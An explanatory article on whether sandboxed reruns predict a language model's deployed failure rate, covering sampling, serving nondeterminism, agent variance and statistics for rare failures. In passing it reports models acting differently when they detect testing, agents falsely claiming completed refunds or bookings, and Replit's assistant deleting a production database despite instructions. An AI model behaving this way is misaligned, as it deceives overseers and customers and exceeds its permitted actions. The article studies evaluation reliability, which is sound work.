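# How well do sandboxed runs of an AI model predict its behavior after release?

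## What is a sandboxed rerun expected to tell us?

Before releasing a language model, developers usually run it many times in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where its mistakes affect nobody outside. They use the results as a guide to how the model will behave once people use it. A sandboxed rerun is one of these repeated runs, on an input that the testers have chosen. The results are an imperfect guide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" between a model's performance in tests before release and its performance in the real world.

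Suppose an online shop wants a new model to run its customer chat, where it can look up orders and issue refunds. The team's main worry is that the model will tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. They write test conversations, run the model on them 1,000 times in a sandbox with a copy of the shop's database, and find no false claims of a refund. The shop expects three million conversations in the first year, and the team wants to know what they can conclude about those from the test.

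The shop can learn less from a sandboxed rerun than it might hope. If the true rate were one false refund in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 runs would still show no false refunds about nine times in ten, and the shop would then have around 300 that year. This calculation generously assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the real ones.

### How a model produces an answer

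A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77, so about a third of runs continue the phrase with "all the" (0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34).

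This drawing is called sampling. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 draws, and each draw depends on the tokens already drawn, so two runs that differ at an early word can produce quite different answers.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters. The model gives each token w a score z(w), and the software turns scores into probabilities with a formula that appears in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides:

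p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

Here T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose the four probabilities above hold at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 raises "all" from 44% to 58% and reduces "that" from 8% to 2%. Raising T to 2 instead brings "all" down to 35% and "that" up to 15%. At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but runs can still differ, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Users also can't always choose the temperature. According to the programming site Real Python, the AI company Anthropic's programming interface rejects any value except 1.0 for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

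The shop's assistant is also an agent. Software runs the model in a loop so that the model can call a tool such as the order database, read the result and choose its next step. The harness is the software that builds the prompts, runs the tools and manages the memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

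The deployed system is the model's weights plus everything around them in real use, including the serving software, the settings, the tools, the users, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction an operator places before every conversation. A sandbox normally has the same weights, but anything else may differ. This is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI could fail, argues for assessing the configured system and its operating conditions along with the model.

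### From test runs to a rate in use

A response's context is everything that conditions it: the prompt, the conversation so far, the system prompt, the tools, the files, and the settings. Let q(c) be the probability that the model shows the behavior in context c. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) calls this the elicitation probability. If we repeatedly sampled answers to the same query, q(c) would be the share that showed the behavior in the long run. A single run shows only whether the behavior occurred that time. For false refunds, q(c) might be 0.2 in one conversation and one in a billion in another.

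The shop cares about prevalence, the share of responses in deployment that show the behavior. If D(c) is the share of deployed responses that arise in context c, then

prevalence = Σ D(c) × q(c)

An average prevalence of one in 10,000 could mean that every conversation carries the same small risk, or that one conversation in 10,000, say one where the customer paid partly by gift card, fails every time and the others never do. In the first case, rerunning any conversation often enough will turn up a failure, but in the second, rerunning an ordinary conversation never will. So it matters whether the 1,000 runs were 1,000 conversations once each or ten conversations a hundred times each. The latter design gives a fair estimate of q for ten contexts but little information about the average.

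The sandbox has its own mix of contexts, S(c), and its own chance of the behavior in each, q′(c). As the runs pile up, the failure rate that the team observes settles towards Σ S(c) × q′(c). Its distance from the prevalence splits into three parts:

observed rate − prevalence
= [observed rate − Σ S(c) q′(c)]
+ [Σ S(c) q′(c) − Σ D(c) q′(c)]
+ [Σ D(c) q′(c) − Σ D(c) q(c)]

The inner terms cancel, so the equation holds for any values. Each bracket is a separate source of error in the test, and only the top one shrinks as the team adds runs.

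**Too few samples.** With 1,000 runs, chance alone can hide a rare failure, and ruling one out takes far more runs than most people guess. The runs also have to be independent. Anthropic warns that trials which share a limitation, such as too little memory on the test machine, tend to fail together, so that 1,000 runs may carry the information of far fewer. (All this assumes that the team can recognize a failure when it happens. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, to take Anthropic's example, and the shop's testers likewise have to compare the chat with the refund records.)

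**A different mix of contexts.** Suppose that q is one in 100,000 in short, polite conversations and one in 100 in long arguments, and that one real conversation in twenty is a long argument. The prevalence is then about one in 2,000. If the team wrote only short, polite tests, its estimate will approach one in 100,000, about fifty times too low, however many tests it runs. Statisticians call a change in the distribution of inputs covariate shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) introduces the term "natural prompt distribution shift" for differences between real users' prompts and those in a model's fine-tuning data. Real users' prompts can differ from a test set in the same way.

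**Contexts that look alike can have different values of q.** A tester can copy a conversation word for word and still miss part of its context. In the sandbox, the refund tool responds at once. In the live shop, it sometimes times out, and a model that expects a confirmation may write one itself. So q can differ even when the text up to that point is the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) formalizes a related case, in which the tasks stay the same but the settings under which the model runs change after the measurement. It does this for conformal prediction, a method of attaching reliability guarantees to a model's answers. The model may also react to signs that it is in a test. The Evaluation Differential measures this effect as the model's rate of a behavior in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like contexts for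 the same tasks.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use nearly the same split for forecasts at OpenAI. They take real past conversations, keep the opening part (the prefix) of each fixed, and have the new model write the next response. Their "prefix fidelity error" is the effect of a different mix of conversations, and their "environment fidelity error" is the effect of a sandbox that does not match production. Separating the two requires the middle quantity, Σ D(c) q′(c), which comes from rerunning the new model's own deployed conversations in the test environment, and those conversations don't exist until after release. The two errors can also have opposite signs, so a test with unusually difficult customers and unusually reliable tools might produce the right rate by luck.

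### Four claims that a test might support

People cite test results in support of statements that differ a lot in strength.

The weakest claim a rerun can support is that the behavior *can occur*. One transcript (the full record of a run) showing the behavior is enough, and the test conversation can be as strange as the tester likes, provided that something like it could come up in use. Much safety testing works this way. Jones and colleagues describe it as standard practice for an evaluation to flag a risk if any output shows the behavior. A test in which the behavior doesn't appear does not refute the claim, and even a positive test proves only a little. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, showing that a system can complete a task is weak evidence about when it will try to, or how reliably it would succeed.

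The team can say that the behavior *occurs at rate r* only if all three brackets are small. This requires enough failures to count, a realistic mix of conversations and a sandbox that behaves like the live shop.

A clean test best supports the claim that the behavior occurs at a rate below *r*. This claim is easier to support than an estimate of the rate itself, because only errors that make the model look better than it is can undermine it. A team that deliberately picks difficult conversations will tend to overestimate the rate, and if the overestimate is below *r*, the true rate is too. This reasoning requires the team to know which conversations are difficult for this particular model, and the sandbox must not make them easier.

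The hardest claim to test is that the behavior *never occurs*, and sampling cannot establish it. The claim requires q(c) = 0 in every context that deployment will ever contain. Under the temperature formula, every token has some chance of being drawn at any temperature above 0, because an exponential is never zero. Every false sentence that could be built from tokens therefore has some chance too, unless the software discards unlikely tokens before it draws. Nucleus sampling does this by keeping only the most likely tokens, up to some total probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that performance depends heavily on the exact test examples and prompts, which makes it hard to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something. A shop that needs "never" does better to get it from the design, for example by giving the assistant no connection to the refund system so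 that it cannot issue a refund.

So the team's 1,000 clean runs support a claim of the "less often than r" kind, about conversations like the ones it tested. Whether r is low enough depends on the harm. For a false refund, prevalence is the natural measure, since the shop can apologize and pay. For a harm that nobody can undo, the chance of even one failure matters more. Jones and colleagues write that chance, for n responses in contexts c₁ to cₙ, as

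1 − (1 − q(c₁)) × (1 − q(c₂)) × … × (1 − q(cₙ))

At a prevalence of one in a million, three million conversations give a 95% chance of at least one failure.

### Forecasting a rate and reproducing an incident

Suppose the shop releases the assistant, and in the third month a customer sends in a screenshot of a false refund. An engineer copies the conversation into the sandbox and runs it twenty times. All twenty runs are clean, but that isn't enough reason to dismiss the incident as a fluke.

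The engineer's rerun has a different purpose from the test before release. That test forecasts an average over conversations that have not happened yet, while the engineer wants to know q at one context. If the screenshot is genuine, that context has already produced a failure, so the behavior can occur even if no rerun reproduces it.

The runs may have been clean because q is low there but not negligible. If q is one in 200, all twenty runs will be clean about 90% of the time. But at that rate, a million such conversations a year would give the shop about 5,000 false refunds.

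The other explanation is that the engineer has not rebuilt the context. Perhaps the refund tool timed out that afternoon, or someone has edited the system prompt since. Thinking Machines found that a model's output can also depend on how many requests the server is handling at that moment, which the chat log does not show. For agents that work on files and live services, Williams and colleagues note that reconstructing the exact external state can be infeasible in practice. In that case, twenty clean runs measure q′ for a similar conversation under more favorable conditions.

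If the failure had recurred, the engineer would have learned much more, because it would have shown that the recorded conditions are enough to produce it. The engineer could then have changed those conditions one at a time to find the cause. Since it did not recur, restoring the missing conditions (the timeout, the old system prompt, a busy server) is likely to be more useful than another hundred runs of the same copy. Counting the original incident as a twenty-first trial and estimating q at 1 in 21 would also be a mistake, since the engineer saw that conversation only because it had failed.

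## Why does the same model give different results on the same input?

A model can answer differently each time it receives exactly the same conversation. Some of this variation comes from deliberate random sampling, and some from rounding differences in the server's arithmetic. Agents vary even more because the files, pages and tools they work with can change between runs.

Users can try to remove the deliberate randomness in two ways, but neither guarantees the same output. They can fix the seed, the number that the random generator starts from, which should repeat the same draws, or they can set the temperature to 0, which eliminates the draws. *CoRun* (2026), which presents a system for repeatable output, notes that the same prompt can produce different token sequences even when users fix both the settings and the seed. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of models that analyze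 customer feedback, cites earlier work that found such variation in hosted services that people expected to be deterministic.

### From rounding to a different answer

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

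(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000
1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

Each 4 in the top line is too small to change the rounded total. The bottom line adds the two 4s first, and their sum is just large enough to change it. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, so the order of addition can still affect them. Thinking Machines added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

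This would do no harm if the server always added in the same order, but it doesn't. Thinking Machines argues that the variation mostly doesn't come from the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor (GPU) finishes its parallel calculations, although that is a common explanation. When a language model generates text, its calculations normally include no step whose result depends on which processor core finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

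The order of addition does change with the batch size, which is the number of requests a server handles together. The server processes each batch using small GPU programs called kernels. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each core a whole sum to add up. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and add the partial totals at the end. This groups the same numbers differently, as in the example above.

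The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the serving program SGLang, explains that a user who repeats a prompt may share a batch with different requests each time. Those requests change only the order of the additions, and none of their text leaks into the answer.

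At temperature 0, a tiny rounding difference usually doesn't change the output, because the top token is well ahead of the next. But if two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the answers can diverge from that point on.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight.

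### What it takes to make output repeatable

Thinking Machines proposed using batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement to one kernel.

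SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source serving programs, soon added modes based on this idea. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the SGLang team reduced the overhead to about 34%. The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why people use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification.

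Later systems try to reduce this overhead. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed, checks it afterwards and rolls back where the check fails, so the overhead falls mainly on requests that need repeatability. *CoRun* builds on the observation that most ordinary kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. It can therefore pad and schedule batches and leave most kernels unchanged.

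Batch size is only part of the problem. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested other things a server may vary, such as whether it processes a long prompt in one piece or in chunks, and whether it reuses stored calculations from an earlier request. They compared the model's raw scores bit by bit. With Llama3.1-8B, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang passed nearly every test, apart from one SGLang configuration. With Gemma3-4B, all four configurations showed mismatches in every category. vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in none of 90 comparisons between different ways of chunking the prompt.

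Scores can differ without changing any words in the output, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug. Their system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than vLLM's ordinary ones.

Repeatable serving would help the shop most after an incident. Qin and colleagues point out that without it, an operator may be unable to reproduce a request, because the result can depend on the load and stored calculations at the time. It would help less with testing before release. If the sandbox runs in deterministic mode and the live service doesn't, a tester who repeats the Feynman prompt 1,000 times sees only one answer, while the public gets 80 different ones.

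Making a model's output repeatable doesn't necessarily reduce the share of conversations that fail. If everything about a conversation is fixed and the model always gives the same reply, the elicitation probability q is either 0 or 1. A conversation that fails will then fail every time, which makes the failure easy to study.

### Small differences grow in agents

A chatbot's answer may be worded differently between runs and still mean the same thing. But an agent acts on what it has written, so a different phrase can lead it to run a different command, get a different result from the tool and eventually reach a different outcome.

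*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this variation. The researchers used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. They tested three open-weight models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. This produced 60,000 transcripts, which they call trajectories.

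Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved 31.4% of tasks on average in one harness, but a team that ran the benchmark once could have reported anything from 28.8% to 32.4%. The runs all used the same 500 tasks, and a different choice of tasks would add more uncertainty.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the spread. Qwen3-32B in the other harness ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature of 0.6, and from 19.8% to 25.2% at 0. Temperature did affect how well some agents performed. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature went from 1 to 0, while Devstral-2 stayed at about 64%. A team that tests at temperature 0 to get steadier results, and then deploys at 1, may therefore be testing a system that behaves noticeably differently from the one it releases,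 without getting steadier results.

Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median was the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. Both are very early in a record that can run to thousands of tokens.

In one of their examples, the agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code", and neither phrase indicated which run would fail. The first run looked inside one file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

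The environment can also change between runs. A page may load more slowly, or a tool may return a different timestamp, and the agent reads these as part of its context. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. They used temperature 0 and batch-invariant inference. If this had made the runs identical, each task would have succeeded every time or never, and the share solved in all three runs would have equaled the average success rate. But a Qwen model had an average success rate of 29.3% and solved only 16.6% of tasks all three times. The other two models also had gaps, so something besides the sampling must still have varied. The environment is the likely cause, although the serving tests by Qin and colleagues suggest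 that batch-invariant kernels may leave some numerical variation too.

In another test, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only the desktop's appearance. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by less, which could have been due to chance, and Kimi's barely changed.

Vague instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state more clearly what counted as success, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, the agent may choose different ones in different runs. Writing a more exact refund policy might make the shop's assistant more consistent than lowering the temperature would.

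### At least once, or every time

An average success rate can't show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. Researchers use two other measures for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If a team runs each task m times and a given task succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

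pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The team then averages over all tasks.

If an agent succeeds at a task in eight of ten runs, any five of those runs include at least one success, because only two failed, so pass@5 is 1. All five runs are successes in 56 of the 252 possible sets of five, so pass^5 is about 0.22. Although the agent usually succeeds at this task, it will fail at least once in five attempts more often than not.

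In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the more elaborate harness solved 34.4% of tasks on one try. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. It helps to set these figures beside two extreme cases with the same average:

| | One try | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has the same 34.4% chance | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Each task always succeeds or always fails | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
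| Measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

In a typical set of five runs, the measured agent solved 15.5% of tasks every time and failed 47.1% every time. On the remaining 37.4%, the result varied between runs. Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a smaller share of such tasks, at 27.1%. It solved 63.5% of tasks on one try, 76.2% at least once in five tries and 49.1% all five times.

The right measure depends on how people use the agent. A programmer can run the agent five times and keep a version that passes the tests, so they benefit from a high pass@5. The shop gets only one attempt at each customer's refund, so it needs a high pass^k, where k is the number of customers who will make the same request.

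### Do newer models still vary?

Better models fail less often, but they still succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each desktop task. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. They measured each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, 0 if they split evenly, and 0.36 if four out of five succeed. Averaged over tasks, consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest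 that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order.

One of that study's two benchmarks simulates customer service, including refunds, so it is close to the shop's case. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, according to a language model that read the transcripts.

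The most recent figures are for much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find simple, grouped in families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across a family.

The prompts in a family differ, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of rerunning. Most of the drop can be explained by compounding, without any special weakness in the models, because four independent attempts with a 97% chance each would all succeed only 88.5% of the time. That is still discouraging. A 97% success rate sounds close to perfect, but a busy service makes far more than four attempts, so the chance that all of them succeed is much lower.

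### Doesn't averaging take care of this?

If run-to-run variation is noise, a team can run the test several times and take the mean. For a benchmark score this works well. The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so nine runs reduce a typical spread of 1.5 points to 0.5. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this spread, detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and an improvement of one point takes 36. (They assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.)

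One run of a benchmark is sometimes enough to estimate a model's overall score. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark on authorization for AI agents, repeated its full test five times on five open-weight models, for 27,000 individual runs. The score from a single repetition differed from the five-repetition mean by 3.0 points on average, and the choice of scenarios added more uncertainty than that. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, also report low variation between runs for their benchmark of coding assistants, although it has only 32 conversations per agent. Its overall score averages six measures over those conversations, so results on individual conversations can change without changing it much.

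*SudoBench* shows that a model's average results can be steady even when outcomes in individual cases change between runs. In a smaller test, it ran 15 pairs of scenarios five times each. The outcome changed between runs in three pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in one for Qwen 3.6 Plus.

The objection fails when one action matters by itself. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance of refunding the wrong amount in a certain kind of conversation. Ten thousand test runs would give a quite precise estimate of that chance but wouldn't reduce it. The next customer to have such a conversation gets a single run, with a 1% chance of the wrong refund.

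Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average score. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

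## How many clean runs does it take to rule out a rare failure?

The shop's 1,000 clean runs do put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that all n runs are clean is then (1 − p)^n. To find the limit, the team looks for the value of p at which a clean test would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

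The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the resulting 95% confidence limit, 3/n for n clean runs, the rule of three. For 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.3%. At three million conversations a year, the test therefore can't rule out 9,000 false refunds.

A million clean runs would bring the shop's limit down to nine failures a year. But a chat service that handles 100 million conversations a day could pass the same test and still have about 300 failures a day.

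A team that wants 99% confidence after a clean test of n runs has to use 4.6/n as its upper limit on the failure rate. If one run fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n. If the checker notices only half of the failures, the 95% limit after a clean test is 6/n. For a clean test, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

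Published results often report zero failures without saying how high the true failure rate could still be. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs of a model. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about one in 930. It is also hard to compare two models when neither fails in testing. The paper's own example is a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after it was trained to write more secure code. Typically, neither version failed in 2,000 runs, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

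### More prompts or more reruns?

The rule of three assumes independent runs, and repeated runs of one prompt meet that assumption only for estimating how often that prompt fails. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. A tester who picks one prompt at random and runs it 10,000 times has a 0.1% chance of finding the problem, because every run gives the same result as the first. A tester who picks 1,000 different prompts at random and runs each once has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000), with a tenth as many runs.

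Most cases lie between this one and the case where all prompts carry the same risk. Let ρ be the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from chance between runs. If σ² is the total variance, the average over n tasks run k times each has variance

(σ²/n) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Reruns reduce only the part with k in it. The average of N separate tasks, run once each, has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

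N = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) measured ρ for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by running it five times on each of 87 long professional tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so ρ, the between-task share of the total, was 0.78. The 435 runs therefore estimated the average score about as precisely as single runs of 106 separate tasks would have. Running each task ten times would have raised that equivalent only to 108 tasks, and further reruns could not have raised it above about 112.

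ρ can change from one round of testing to the next. In the first round, the result (pass, partial credit or fail) varied across the five runs for 25.3% of the 87 tasks. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 of those tasks with the same configuration, the result varied for 46.0% of them.

A team that has seen no failures has no data on how they cluster, and the ρ for failures may be quite different from the ρ for ordinary scores. When 870 runs on 87 tasks are all clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.34% if every task carries the same risk and 3.4% if each task either always fails or never does. It is safer to count tasks than runs unless the team has reason to think the risk is spread evenly.

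Reruns are still worth doing, because some failures occur only rarely on any one prompt but can occur on many prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it complied with 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, a difference between the two models that the single answers did not show.

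Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick anyone. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. For the worst of its 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. The example is extreme, and the researchers deliberately show the worst rewording, but it means that even a very precise estimate of q for one prompt may be of little use in predicting the risk when a customer asks the same thing in other words.

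A team with a fixed budget can also use early results to decide which prompts to rerun. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) bases this choice on the results of a few runs per prompt and on similarities between prompts.

### Forecasting from near misses

The shop's 1,000 runs all count as clean, but the model may have come much closer to a false refund in some conversations than in others. Jones and colleagues use these differences. They estimate the elicitation probability q for each test prompt, look at how q grows among the riskiest prompts, and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts.

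They first turn each q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the far end of this curve is close to a straight line on a log scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n deployed prompts, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, whose tail has this shape.

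Here is how the extrapolation might go for the shop, with invented numbers. The top two rows come from the line where the team has data, and the others extend it:

| One conversation in | has a q of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

From each row to the next, ψ rises by the same amount, which in this example multiplies −ln q by two thirds. Every conversation in the test had at most a small chance of failing, but the forecast is that the conversation most likely to fail out of a million will fail about once in 15 tries.

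To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, q was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have been very far off.

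The method assumes that test and deployed prompts come from the same distribution. Of the three errors in the shop's test, it addresses only the shortage of samples. Jones and colleagues tried it only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and the shop would need it to work for one 3,000 times larger.

The forecasts did worse on real users' prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

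Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into parts. Some of it is noise, since the line depends on a few extreme scores. The usual way of placing those scores on the graph also tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The tail may also curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most serious error comes from a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. If one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The scores of ordinary prompts may not show that such prompts exist, and then no way of drawing the line would correct the forecast.

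Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. Training a model against the score that is supposed to measure its risk may improve the score without making the model safer. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the trained model with measurements that the training never used.

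### Making rare failures common

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to change the model so that it fails often and then correct for the change. Suppose a bad reply has a chance of one in 100,000 under the real model and one in ten under an altered one. A thousand runs of the altered model will produce about 100 bad replies. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, because the real model is 10,000 times less likely to write it. The total is 0.01 failures in 1,000 runs, or one in 100,000, which matches the real model's rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 runs to see one failure.

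Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also used such estimates to forecast the highest risk among new prompts. The forecast was accurate, but they had randomly split one pool of rewordings into tested and new prompts, so nearly every new prompt closely resembled a tested one. That will be less true of prompts from real customers.

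Reichherzer and colleagues compare the model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then apply the change in reverse until the failure becomes common. From about 1,000 labeled runs of this altered model, they estimate how often it fails and how quickly the failure rate falls as the probabilities return to those of the real model. They use these to estimate the real model's failure rate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they found by direct counting, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000.

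Importance sampling on the same runs sometimes gave badly wrong estimates. If the altered model fails in different ways from the real one, its runs contain few or none of the failures that matter, and the tester can't tell from those runs alone which kinds are missing. For this reason, the estimate for one version of the model on one coding task was about 77 times too low. The extrapolated estimate was only 31% too high in that case, although in others it was up to eight times too low or five times too high.

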